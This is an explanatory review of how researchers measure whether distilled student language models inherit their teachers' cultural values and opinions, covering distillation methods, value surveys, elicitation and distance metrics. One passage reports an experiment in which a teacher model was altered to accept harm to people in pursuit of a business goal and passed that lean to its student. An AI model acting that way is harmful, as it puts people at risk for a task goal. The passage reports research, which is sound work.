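# Measuring cultural value drift between teacher models and their distilled students

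## What does it mean for a student model to drift from its teacher's values?

Knowledge distillation trains one machine-learning model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers use it mostly to get a small, cheap model that works nearly as well as a large, expensive one. With language models, they usually want to pass on skills such as arithmetic or coding. But language models also answer questions about immigration, or about what grown children owe their parents, and their answers lean one way or another. A student that learns its teacher's arithmetic may or may not pick up these leanings too, and its arithmetic scores don't show whether it has.

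The term "distillation" goes back to *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015), which describes training a small image classifier to reproduce the probabilities that a larger one gave to every possible label, including the wrong ones. The probabilities of the wrong labels matter because they show which classes the large model treats as similar. For example, it is unlikely to mistake a picture of a BMW for a garbage truck, but far less likely to mistake it for a carrot. On handwritten digits, the large network made 67 errors, while a small network made 146 after ordinary training and 74 when it also had to match the large network's probabilities. Hinton and his co-authors then removed every 3 from the student's training images. After they corrected a single bias term, the student still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. This was an early sign that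 a student can learn things its training examples do not contain.

### Four forms of distillation

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and at each step it gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The direct descendant of the 2015 method trains the student to match those probabilities. Write c for the text so far, q for the teacher's probabilities and p for the student's. The loss at one position, as Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, set it out, is

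L = −Σₐ q(a | c) · log p(a | c)

where the sum runs over every token a. This equals a constant plus the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between teacher and student, a measure of how far apart two distributions are, so the loss is lowest when p equals q. Suppose the next token settles the answer to an opinion question, and the teacher gives 0.6 to "support", 0.3 to "neutral" and 0.1 to "oppose". A student that minimises the loss ends up with the same three numbers. It has received the teacher's favourite answer, and also the runner-up and the strength of the preference.

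Fine-tuning on text the teacher wrote passes on less. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, developed this form for machine translation: the teacher writes an output ŷ for each input x, and the student trains on the pairs as it would on any other text. The loss is

L = −log p(ŷ | x)

and the teacher's probabilities no longer appear in it. If the developer collects only the teacher's likeliest answer to the opinion question, that answer is "support" every time, and the loss is lowest for a student that gives "support" a probability of 1. The teacher's hesitation is gone. Drawing many random answers from the teacher would bring the 6:3:1 proportions back, at the cost of many more queries. For longer texts any one output is a sliver of what the teacher might have written; in a German–English test, Kim and Rush found that the output they kept held on average 1.3% of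 the teacher's total probability.

Still, this form needs only the teacher's text, so it works on models whose owners don't release the probabilities. A Reuters review in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes a typical case. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with a second OpenAI model and used the resulting 10,750 bilingual examples to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B.

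A known weakness of training on fixed text is that the student continues its own writing in use, and one unusual choice may lead it into contexts the teacher's text never covered. On-policy distillation addresses this by having the student write and the teacher score. *On-policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, 2023) introduced a version in which the teacher doesn't need to write any text. The student produces an answer, the teacher supplies its own probabilities at each token of that answer, and the student is trained to move towards them.

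Developers must also choose the direction of the divergence. Forward KL penalises the student for missing options the teacher finds likely. Reverse KL penalises it for producing options the teacher finds unlikely, and a student too small to match the teacher exactly tends to settle on one of the teacher's favoured options and drop the others. On opinion questions, that could leave a student more one-sided than its teacher. In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) separately varied who wrote the text and the direction of the divergence, and found that student-written text combined with reverse KL reduced the incidental transfer of the teacher's style. Although this result concerns style rather than opinion, it gives reason to expect that the form of distillation affects which traits transfer unintentionally. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes an industrial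 use of the same combination, in which separate expert models were trained for domains such as mathematics and coding, then merged into one student using on-policy distillation with a reverse KL loss.

The remaining form of distillation starts with a pruned copy of the teacher. In *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice*, Sreenivas, Muralidharan and colleagues (2024) ranked the parts of a model by importance, removed the least important, and retrained the rest to match the original model's token probabilities. They reduced Llama 3.1 from 8 billion parameters to about 4 billion, using 94 billion tokens of retraining, and Mistral NeMo from 12 billion to 8 billion, using 380 billion. The loss is the same as in plain probability matching, but the student starts with weights taken from the teacher.

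Some developers of models for a particular language or country make small models by pruning and distilling larger ones. *Mi:dm 2.0 Korea-centric Bilingual Language Models* (2026) describes a small model that went through two rounds of pruning and distillation from a larger model in the same family, and *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026) applies the method to Polish. Developers of such models may well want the student to keep the teacher's cultural lean.

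Sreenivas and colleagues did not have the original training data, so before distilling they fine-tuned each teacher on about 100 billion tokens of their own data. Each student therefore learned from a slightly different model than the one the teacher's makers had released, and a comparison of student and teacher has to specify which version of the teacher it means.

Real pipelines mix forms of distillation. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba's team trained six smaller models first on text from larger Qwen3 models and then on-policy, using one of two large models to score the smaller models' own outputs.

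### Stances, expressed values and defaults

A stance is the position a model's answer takes on one question: support, neutral or oppose. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) builds its measure of values from stances. The researchers ask a model questions such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?", collect five answers to each, and have GPT-4o estimate the probability of each stance for every answer. They define the model's value on a topic as the average of these estimates over all the questions on that topic. "Expressed value" is a safer name for this average, because it is disputed whether anything stable lies behind the answers. A cultural default is a narrower concept. It is the stance a model takes when the prompt names no country, group or character to answer for, which is how most people ask.

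Value drift is a change in the stances a model expresses, caused by training. Bhatia and colleagues measure it by subtracting the probability of a stance at an earlier checkpoint from its probability at a later one. After they fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and a chatbot, the probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38. When they fine-tuned the same model on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers, the probability of a neutral answer changed by only 0.01, while that of a supportive answer rose by 0.15. Neither dataset was designed to teach opinions about immigration. Bhatia and colleagues suspect that the neutrality came from GPT-3.5, which wrote the chatbot's side of the WildChat conversations. If they are right, fine-tuning on WildChat was effectively distillation from GPT-3.5.

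Value drift matters because a few large models supply training material for a great many small ones. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (Adhikesaven, Sun and Min, 2026) traced the published ancestry of four language-model releases and found 1,060 dependencies on other models and datasets, in chains up to eight steps long. Not all of these are distillation, since the count includes models that filtered data or judged outputs, and the total is a lower bound because it covers only what developers disclosed. Documents reviewed by Reuters show distillation in China moving from academic experiments into mainstream industrial use. Many developers can also switch teachers at once. The Information's *Google’s Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down* reports that Chinese developers turned to Gemini after Anthropic and OpenAI acted against the practice. If students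 take on their teachers' defaults, a slant in one widely used model could appear in dozens of products whose makers never chose it. If they do not, a developer who picked a teacher for its careful handling of contested questions cannot count on getting that in the student.

### Four outcomes and four scores

After distillation, a student may have moved towards its teacher, kept its earlier stance, moved away from both, or overshot the teacher's position. Or it may answer less coherently, supporting a policy when a question is worded one way and opposing it when the wording changes. A single average can easily hide which of these has happened.

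Take an agreement score of the kind that Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, use with opinion-poll questions on which two groups of people disagree. Count the model's answers that match the majority in group 1, and divide by the number that match the majority in either group. A score of 1 means the model always sides with group 1, 0 means it always sides with group 2, and 0.5 means equal alignment. Now suppose four measurements:

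| Model | Agreement score |
|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.70 |
| Student before distillation | 0.40 |
| Student after distillation | 0.60 |
| Control student | 0.50 |

The teacher-student gap is the finished student's score minus the teacher's, or 0.60 − 0.70 = −0.10. The movement is the finished student's score minus its own earlier score, or 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20. Both count as value drift, although the movement here brought the student closer to its teacher. Some gap is normal even when training goes well. Hinton and colleagues noted that a small model typically cannot match its targets exactly.

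A control student is used to estimate how much of the 0.20 shift came from the teacher. It is a copy of the same starting model and goes through the same training, with the same prompts and the same number of examples, but on answers from a different source. In the example, the control moved from 0.40 to 0.50, so half of the student's shift would have happened anyway, perhaps because any fine-tuning on tidy question-and-answer text pushes this model in that direction. Inheritance is the student's movement towards the teacher minus the control's, which here is 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10. Because both copies began at 0.40, subtracting the control's final score from the student's gives the same result, 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10.

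On this scale, a student that answers incoherently can look as if it has inherited its teacher's values. A student so damaged by training that it picks options at random would score about 0.5. If it started at 0.40 and its teacher scored 0.70, it would seem to have moved a third of the way to its teacher. Asking each question several times in different words reveals the random answers, which the average score alone does not.

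### Why the teacher and the finished student are not enough

Many comparisons of released models have only two of the four scores, the teacher's and the finished student's. In the example above, these are 0.70 and 0.60. The same two scores would also result if the student had scored 0.60 before distillation and never changed, or if it had risen from 0.40 to 0.60 while the control did the same. The gap is −0.10 in all three cases, but inheritance is 0.10 in the first and zero in the other two.

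Students commonly resemble their teachers before distillation begins. Matching token probabilities is simplest when both models have the same vocabulary, so Piskorz and colleagues took teacher and student from the same model family. Agarwal and colleagues used T5 models that were all pretrained on the same data. A pruned student is the extreme case because it is the teacher with parts removed, and its score before retraining reflects the damage from pruning more than an earlier set of values. A small gap between teacher and student therefore tends to be the weakest evidence of transfer in the forms of distillation that pass on the most information.

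Researchers who control the training can make a better comparison. Liu and colleagues train two copies of a student, each on answers from one of two teachers with opposite leanings, and subtract one copy's score from the other's. Each copy serves as the other's control, so any difference in their scores must come from the teachers' answers or from chance. The subtraction can't show how much of the difference each teacher produced.

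For that, a middle case helps, as an experiment by Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, illustrates. They made two altered versions of one teacher, one readier to accept harm to people in pursuit of a business goal and one more inclined to avoid it, and kept the unaltered original as a third. In their on-policy test all three scored a student's answers to the same knowledge questions. Afterwards the student of the harm-accepting teacher avoided harm in 28.4% of test scenarios and the student of the harm-avoiding teacher in 35.8%. With only those two numbers, one would naturally share the 7.4-point difference between the teachers. But the student of the unaltered teacher came out at 35.5%. Nearly all of the difference came from the harm-accepting side. (The student here was Qwen2.5-7B; with another, Granite-4.1-8B, both teachers had a visible effect.)

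The choice of control also requires judgement. If the control student learns from a second model that leans the same way as the teacher, both students will shift together, and subtracting one shift from the other will show no inheritance even if there was a lot. Human-written text avoids this problem, but it differs from the teacher's text in length and polish, and those differences might shift stances by themselves. Model-written answers that are independent of the teacher may be hard to find because so many models descend from the same few ancestors.

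## Which surveys and moral tests are given to language models, and how?

To interpret a teacher-student gap of −0.10, readers need to know which questions the models answered and how researchers scored the answers. Most of the questionnaires come from research on people, and they fall into three kinds according to how they are scored. Attitude questions have no right answer, so the result is a position on a scale. Closeness scores use the same sort of question but measure how close a model's answers are to those of a human population. Moral tests with an answer key mark each response correct or incorrect. A single question can belong to more than one kind. For example, "How important is God in your life?" is an attitude question when a researcher reports that a model answered 3 out of 10, and part of a closeness score when she compares that 3 with the average answer in Denmark.

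### Attitude questions

The World Values Survey (WVS) has run since 1981. *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* (Kazemi, Gerhardt and colleagues, 2024) describes its seventh wave as having 259 core questions and covering representative samples of adults in 66 countries. One item asks how far people agree that employers should favour their own country's people over immigrants when jobs are scarce. The WVS has no overall score. Researchers choose different sets of questions and report a position on each question. Kazemi and colleagues kept 94 questions and dropped those about happiness and trust in neighbours, because the answers depend on a person's own experience.

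Geert Hofstede's Value Survey Module grew out of a questionnaire for IBM employees. Arora, Kaffee and Augenstein (2022), in *Probing Pre-Trained Language Models for Cross-Cultural Differences in Values*, used its 24 questions, one of which asks how important it is to have enough time for personal or home life. Four questions feed each of six dimensions: power distance, individualism, uncertainty avoidance, masculinity, long-term orientation and indulgence. In the 2013 version of the module, the individualism score is

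35(m₄ − m₁) + 35(m₉ − m₆) + C

where each m is a group's average answer and 1 means "of utmost importance". Groups score high if they care more about personal time (m₁) and interesting work (m₆) than about job security (m₄) and a job their family respects (m₉). Users choose the constant C themselves, to bring their scores into a convenient range, so a single score means little. C cancels when a researcher subtracts a teacher's score from a student's. Critics of the module object to treating a country as a culture, and *Religiosity, neutrality, fairness, skepticism, and societal tranquility* adds the complaint that one company's staff are a poor basis for claims about nations.

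The Moral Foundations Questionnaire measures moral concerns. Aksoy (2024), in *Whose Morality Do They Speak?*, gave the second version, MFQ-2, to four models in eight languages. Respondents rate from 1 to 5 how well each of 36 statements describes them, and the ratings are averaged into a score for each of six foundations: care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. For example, the statement that harder-working people should end up with more money counts towards proportionality. The first version had a single fairness score, which did not separate people who want equal shares from people who want shares to follow effort. A high score means that the respondent endorses that concern, and the scoring does not treat high scores as better than low ones. The foundations are correlated in human data, as Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) note in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large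 Language Models*, so if a student's loyalty and authority scores both move, that may be one change rather than two.

Shalom Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire describes people and asks respondents to rate, from 1 to 6, how much they are like each one. A typical portrait, which *AI Psychometrics* quotes from the 57-item revised version, is "Thinking up new ideas and being creative is important to her." The answers give scores for ten basic values, or 19 in the refined theory. Researchers usually subtract each respondent's average over all 57 items, because some people rate everything highly. The scores then show how much the respondent values creativity, say, compared with security. The correction matters for models too, because a student that has merely become more agreeable would otherwise seem to hold every value more strongly.

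### The Inglehart–Welzel map

The best-known summary of the WVS places countries on a map using ten questions. In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023) asked five GPT models all ten. Eight of the questions cover happiness, trust in other people, respect for authority, signing petitions, the importance of God, whether homosexuality and abortion are justifiable, and national pride. In the other two, respondents pick two national goals out of four, such as maintaining order or protecting free speech, and up to five qualities children should learn at home, such as obedience or imagination.

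To turn answers into coordinates, researchers first standardise them: they subtract the human average for each question and divide by the standard deviation, so that a ten-point scale doesn't outweigh a four-point one. Principal component analysis then finds the weighted sums of the ten answers that capture the most variation. The first two sums, after a rotation that makes them easier to interpret, become the axes, and a fixed rescaling puts them in the units of the published map:

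x = 1.81 · PC₁ + 0.38

y = 1.61 · PC₂ − 0.01

A country's position is the average of its respondents' positions. To place a model, Tao and colleagues standardise its answers with the human averages, apply the human weights and rescale the result as they do for people, so its answers don't affect where the axes lie.

A position further right on the map indicates more weight on self-expression, including tolerance of diversity and environmental protection, and less on economic and physical security. A position further up indicates less weight on religion, traditional family values and authority. Researchers measure cultural difference by the straight-line distance between two points. On Tao and colleagues' map, GPT-4o was 0.20 from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan.

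Two axes can't capture all the variation in ten answers. In the same study, they captured 39% of the variation among individual respondents, compared with the usual figure of above 70% for country averages. The map therefore distinguishes countries better than individual respondents, and a model is more like a respondent than a country. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, point out that two models can share a position on the map and still disagree on individual questions. A student can therefore match its teacher's position exactly without having adopted its stances.

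Studies also differ in how they construct the map. Tao and colleagues fitted the axes to individual answers and kept 107 countries and territories, while Nguyen and Ahmad fitted them to country averages and kept 88. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) also used individual answers, with survey weights, to place open-weight models. If a teacher's coordinates came from one study and a student's from another, the difference between them would reflect differences between the maps as well as between the models.

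### Closeness to a human population

Some closeness scores compare answers question by question instead of measuring distance on the map. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) does this with GlobalOpinionQA, a set of 2,203 questions from the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the WVS. In one question, people choose between a good democracy and a strong economy. The tested model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%, while 41.2% of Americans and 83.1% of Russians chose it. A country's score is the average similarity, from 0 to 1, between the model's probabilities and the shares of people who chose each option. A score of 1 for Russia would mean that the model's probabilities exactly matched the shares of Russians choosing each option on every question.

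OpinionQA does the same for the United States. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) built it for *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, using 1,498 questions from 15 Pew polls and the answers of 60 demographic groups. One item asks how much easy legal access to guns contributes to gun violence, with options from "a great deal" to "not at all". The score again runs from 0 to 1, but it accounts for the order of the options. If everyone in a group answered "a great deal", a model that answers "a fair amount" scores higher than one that answers "not at all". Santurkar and colleagues call their dataset a probe and warn against optimising for it, since no model can match both Democrats and Republicans on abortion.

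Closeness scores don't show the direction in which a model differs from a group, so they can miss drift between teacher and student. If everyone in a country answers 3 on a five-point question, a teacher that answers 2 and a student that answers 4 get the same score. The agreement score that Liu and colleagues use avoids this problem by placing two opposed groups at opposite ends of one scale. With OpinionQA or GlobalOpinionQA, a researcher has to compare the models' answers directly.

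### Moral tests with an answer key

ETHICS, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released in 2020, contains more than 130,000 examples on justice, duty, virtue, utility and commonsense morality. In one justice item, a cleaner says she deserves pay from her boss because she cleans the house every day. In a companion item, she says she deserves a brand-new car for the same reason. The answer key marks the first claim reasonable and the second unreasonable, and a model's score is the share of its judgements that match the key. A stricter score for justice gives credit only when the model judges every item in a companion group correctly.

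MoralChoice, by Nino Scherrer and colleagues (2023), has 1,367 scenarios with two possible actions each. In 687 of them, one action is clearly better, as in "Should I stop for a pedestrian on the road?", so researchers can mark the answers right or wrong. The other 680 are deliberately ambiguous, such as whether to tell a white lie. For these, researchers measure the probability that the model gives to each action, so the scenarios serve as attitude questions in the form of a moral test.

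Social Chemistry 101, which Maxwell Forbes and colleagues published in 2020, is a collection of 292,000 rules of thumb, such as "It is rude to run a blender at 5am." Crowd workers labelled the rules for moral approval, cultural pressure and assumed legality, among other things. Researchers test a model by having it predict the labels, so the score measures its agreement with those workers.

On tests of this kind, a lower score after distillation may reflect lost ability rather than changed values. Students are usually smaller than their teachers, and a small model may miss a negation or lose the thread of a long scenario. Aksoy describes earlier work in which multilingual models had trouble with exactly these features of moral statements. Suppose a teacher gets 90% of two-choice items right. The student shares all its moral judgements but fails to understand a fifth of the items and guesses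 on those. Its expected score is

0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82%

That is a drop of 8 points without any change in values. The pattern of errors can help separate the two explanations. If the student has become more tolerant of lying, most of its new errors should be approvals of lies that the answer key labels as wrong. If it no longer understands the items, it should err in both directions and do worse on reading questions of similar length with no moral content.

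A perfect score is also weak evidence about a model's cultural values, because test builders prefer items on which their annotators agree, and those items are the least likely to show a difference between cultures.

### Putting the questions to a model

There are three common ways to collect a model's answer, and researchers can add a persona to any of them.

**Reading option probabilities.** The researcher gives the model the question with lettered options and reads the probability it assigns to each letter as the next token. Suppose the four substantive answers to the gun question get 0.30, 0.12, 0.12 and 0.06, "Refused" gets 0.20, and unlisted words get the other 0.20. Santurkar and colleagues divide the four answers by their sum, 0.60, to get 0.50, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.10. They report refusal separately, as 0.20 out of the 0.80 on listed options, or 25%. Neither calculation counts the 0.20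 on unlisted words. If those words would have begun a sentence such as "As an AI, I have no opinion", the method misses a refusal, and a model that would nearly always decline in conversation can appear to have a well-defined opinion.

Arora and colleagues adapted this method to older models that fill in a blank. They turned the item on personal time into a sentence with its last word missing, a format in which the model cannot refuse, and subtracted the log-probability of "unimportant" from that of "important". In *Measuring the Machine*, Johnson (2026) scores several paraphrases of each WVS question, averages the results and corrects for answer words that the model tends to favour. All of these methods need access to the model's probabilities.

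**Sampling answers.** When a model's probabilities aren't available, researchers can ask the same question repeatedly and count the answers. Nguyen and Ahmad asked each question ten times under one fixed prompt. Ten answers give only a rough estimate. If the true probability of an option is 0.3, the standard error is about 14 percentage points with ten answers and below 5 with 100. The results also depend on the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's choices are. Tao and colleagues set it to zero, which makes a model give its most likely answer almost every time, and varied the wording instead. At temperature zero, a teacher that gives "support" a probability of 0.6 and a student that gives it 1.0 both answer "support", so their answers would not show that the student had lost the teacher's uncertainty.

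When answers are sampled, refusals leave missing data. In Nguyen and Ahmad's study, Llama-3.1-8B declined the questions on homosexuality and abortion under all 30 prompts, and AceGPT-7B, a model for Arabic speakers, declined the one on national pride. They left both models off the map because a position needs all ten answers. As an illustration, they also replaced AceGPT's missing answer with the midpoint of the scale, which put the model nearest to countries in East Asia and Eastern Europe, but they don't endorse that result. Missing answers are a serious problem for studying distillation because the map can't show an important change, a student answering a question that its teacher declines.

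In **free writing**, the model answers in its own words and a second model classifies the stance, as Bhatia and colleagues did with GPT-4o. This is closest to how people use chatbots, and it captures qualifications that a single-letter answer leaves out. When Durmus and colleagues asked whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable, their model chose "Depends on the situation" and then added that, as an AI system, it doesn't make moral judgements. A researcher using option probabilities would record this as an answer, while one reading the text might well record a refusal. A classifier limited to support, neutral and oppose will probably label it neutral, along with answers that do weigh both sides. Checking a sample of the labels by hand is worthwhile because the classifier may have leanings of its own, especially when it belongs to the same family as the teacher.

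Some studies assign the model a persona. Tao and colleagues told models to answer as an average human being born and living in a named country. Durmus and colleagues asked how someone from a given country would respond. Santurkar and colleagues tried three ways of assigning the model to an American group: an earlier survey answer stating the person's group, a short biography, and a direct instruction to pretend to be a member. Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, described the values of individual WVS respondents in words, had models answer as each of those people, and averaged the answers for each country.

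A persona prompt tests how well a model can imitate a group, which is different from the stance the model takes by default. In the study by Tao and colleagues, naming the country reduced GPT-4o's distance from Jordan from 4.10 to 0.36 but raised its distance from Finland from 0.20 to 2.43. A student could keep its teacher's defaults and lose its skill at imitating Jordanians, or the reverse. The two kinds of prompt are not fully distinct, because even the "default" prompt in that study told the model that it was an average human being. It did so for a practical reason, since a question about pride in one's nationality makes little sense to a respondent without one.

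Giving a model a persona does not prevent all refusals. GPT-3.5-turbo still declined the abortion question in 30 of 1,070 cases when answering for named countries. Tao and colleagues recorded these refusals as missing data. They could not place the model's version of Libya on their cultural map because the model did not answer one of the ten questions under any wording.

### What human answers can anchor

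A teacher-student gap of half a unit on the map is hard to judge alone, but easier to judge beside the distances between countries in human survey data. A change of stance is most interesting on questions that divide people, and the survey data can show which questions those are, but not which stance is right.

Averages are the weakest part of the anchor. If half a country answers 1 and the other half 10, the average is 5.5, and a model that always answers 5 or 6 will look like a good match even though nobody gave those answers. Durmus and colleagues acknowledge that pooling answers by country hides disagreement, and their results show how large that disagreement can be. About 31% of Russians called sex between unmarried adults morally unacceptable, and 42.1% called it acceptable. When asked to answer as a Russian, the model gave "unacceptable" 73.9% and "acceptable" 0.5%.

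Comparing whole distributions is safer, as Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) do in *Multilingual != Multicultural* with model answers in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese. It also exposes the persistent mismatch that Abels and colleagues found, in which model answers vary far less than those of real people in the same country. The sixth wave of the WVS asked about internet use, and *Implicit bias in digital health* points out that this lets researchers separate people who are online from people who are not. Differences between these groups matter for models because models learn mainly from what people online write.

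The age of the survey data also matters. Tao and colleagues pooled survey rounds from 2005 to 2022, and countries' values changed during those years. According to the World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023), populations tend to drift towards secular and self-expressive values as they become richer and better educated. A model that doesn't match a country's position on the map may differ from the country today, or only from the country at the time of the survey. This affects claims about which country a model resembles more than it affects measurements of the gap between teacher and student, because both models are compared with the same data.

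Translation adds another uncertainty. Native speakers who checked the national questionnaires for Kazemi and colleagues found that the Hausa version used a word for "terrorism" where the English had "crime". In the Vietnamese version, an item about mothers who work for pay was instead about mothers who spend too much time working. Some of the apparent difference between two countries therefore comes from differences in the questions, and a model given only the English wording is not answering the same question as people who read a mistranslated version.

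## How is the difference between a teacher's and a student's answers calculated?

For each question, a researcher records the share each model gives to each answer option, either by reading the model's probabilities or by counting its repeated answers. Several formulas can express the difference between the teacher's and the student's shares as a single number. The choice of formula can change which of two students appears to have moved further from the teacher.

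### One question and two students

Take a statement with four ordered options, scored from 1 to 4, and these invented results:

| Model | Strongly agree (1) | Agree (2) | Disagree (3) | Strongly disagree (4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Student A | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Student B | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.20 |

The simplest check is whether the models have the same most likely answer. For all three, that answer is "strongly agree", so by this measure neither student has drifted. The check misses large changes that leave the top answer the same, and when two answers are nearly tied, it counts a tiny change that swaps them as a full disagreement. *RADIUS* (Łajewska, Davidson and colleagues, 2026) reports both problems in a comparison of simulated survey respondents with real ones. On a question about spending on big cities, the most common answer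 was the same in both groups, but 98% of simulated respondents gave it, against 58% of real ones. On a question about limiting sugar, the most common answers differed, although the two groups' answers were closer overall than on the cities question.

The difference of means compares average scores, which are calculated by multiplying each score by its share of the answers and adding the results. The teacher's mean is 1.5, student A's is 1.9 and student B's is 1.6. B's mean is close to the teacher's even though B never gives either of the middle answers, which make up 40% of the teacher's. B's answers moved towards both ends of the scale, and the two shifts nearly cancelled in the mean.

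Total variation compares the shares option by option:

TV = ½ Σᵢ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

where p is the teacher's list and q the student's. For A this is ½(0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1) = 0.2, and for B it is ½(0.2 + 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.2) = 0.4. The result is the smallest fraction of the teacher's answers that would have to change to give the student's list, one in five for A and two in five for B.

Total variation is empirically linked to how often the top answer changes. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) examined 802 compressed or otherwise perturbed copies of 19 models. The share of next-token choices that changed was typically 1.05 times the average total variation. This link holds for averages over many tokens but not for a single question, as with B, whose top answer is unchanged despite a total variation of 0.4. It may not carry over to distillation, because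 the compression methods mostly disturbed the models in no particular direction, while distillation pushes a student towards a target.

KL divergence, which probability matching minimises, is awkward for comparing finished models. It becomes infinite if the student gives zero to an option the teacher uses, as B does with "agree". Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids this by comparing each list with the average of the two, m = (p + q)/2:

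JS = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m)

With base-2 logarithms, the Jensen–Shannon divergence ranges from 0 to 1 and is 0.07 for A and 0.31 for B. Many papers report its square root, the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0.27 for A and 0.56 for B. Papers use the abbreviation JSD for both measures. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) uses it for the distance, while Łajewska and colleagues use it for the divergence.

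Total variation and Jensen–Shannon don't depend on the order of the options, so moving 0.2 from "strongly agree" to "agree" counts as much as moving it to "strongly disagree". The Wasserstein distance, also known as the earth mover's distance, multiplies each share moved by the number of steps it moves. The quickest way to calculate it is to keep a running total of each model's shares and add up the absolute differences between the totals. The teacher's running totals after each of the first three options are 0.6, 0.9 and 1.0. Student A's are 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, so its distance is 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.4. Student B's stay at 0.8, so its distance is 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.5.

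| Measure | Student A | Student B | Closer to the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top answer | same | same | tie |
| Difference of means | 0.4 | 0.1 | B |
| Total variation | 0.20 | 0.40 | A |
| Jensen–Shannon distance | 0.27 | 0.56 | A |
| Wasserstein distance | 0.4 | 0.5 | A |

The Wasserstein distance is most informative when compared with the difference of means. For A the two are equal, because its answers shifted only towards disagreement. For B the Wasserstein distance is five times the difference of means, a sign that answers moved in both directions. One drawback of the Wasserstein distance is that it treats all steps as equal, so a move from "strongly agree" to "agree" counts as much as a move from "agree" to "disagree", which reverses the stance.

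Common closeness scores use different distances. Durmus and colleagues average 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon distance over all questions. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026) gives the OpinionQA score as the average of 1 − W/(N − 1), where W is the Wasserstein distance and N is the number of options. With the teacher in place of the human group, the first formula gives A 0.73 and B 0.44, and the second gives them 0.87 and 0.83. A similarity of 0.8 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the formula. According to *Demographic Pluralism* (2026), 59.3% of GlobalOpinionQA questions have ordered options, so a Jensen–Shannon score discards usable information about order on more than half of them. That paper also reports a hybrid score that uses Wasserstein for ordered questions and Jensen–Shannon for the rest, which seems a sensible default for comparing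 teacher and student too.

### Distance on the map

On the Inglehart–Welzel map, the straight-line distance between two models is

d = √((x₁ − x₂)² + (y₁ − y₂)²)

Nguyen and Ahmad placed GPT-4o at (3.66, 0.18) and Yi-6B, a small Chinese model, at (3.28, 0.53). The distance between them is √(0.38² + 0.35²) = 0.52, about an eighth of the distance Tao and colleagues found between GPT-4o and Jordan. Since models from different developers can be this close, a short distance between a teacher and its student is weak evidence that the student inherited the teacher's values.

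Versions of the map also differ in their scoring. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) weights the questions equally, so half a unit on its map may not equal half a unit on Tao and colleagues' map.

### Shifts that cancel

Map coordinates are averages of scores, so opposite shifts can cancel out. Suppose a teacher rates the justifiability of homosexuality at 8 out of 10 and abortion at 6, and its student rates both at 7. Both models average 7, even though their answers to each question differ by one point.

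Measuring the distance on each question before averaging captures both shifts, and gives an average distance of 1 point in the example. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) uses this method for 193 WVS questions. The average distance doesn't show direction, so a study of drift also needs the signed differences.

Gains and losses can also fall on different groups of people. Czolgowski and Iyasele fine-tuned Bielik-11B, a Polish model, on WVS answers from the five demographic groups it imitated worst. The model got better at imitating all five, but the groups it imitated worst changed from elderly Americans to elderly Chinese people.

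The best evidence on how much an average can hide comes from research on compression, especially quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) compared quantized models with their originals on seven question-answering tests. Accuracy changed by no more than about 2 points, yet up to 13.6% of answers "flipped" from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Counting changes from one wrong answer to another would have added 20–40% to the number of flips on multiple-choice tests.

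The balance between flips is surprising, since a random disturbance should turn more right answers wrong than wrong answers right. Dutta and colleagues explain it by the margin between a model's two most likely options. On a general-knowledge test, one large Llama model had an average margin of 0.76 when it was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. Wrong answers, with their smaller margins, changed more often. One 4-bit method changed 13.2% of them and 5.0% of the right ones. Margins should also matter for opinion questions, even though these have no right answers. A student is most likely to change its top answer where its starting model's top two options were nearly tied.

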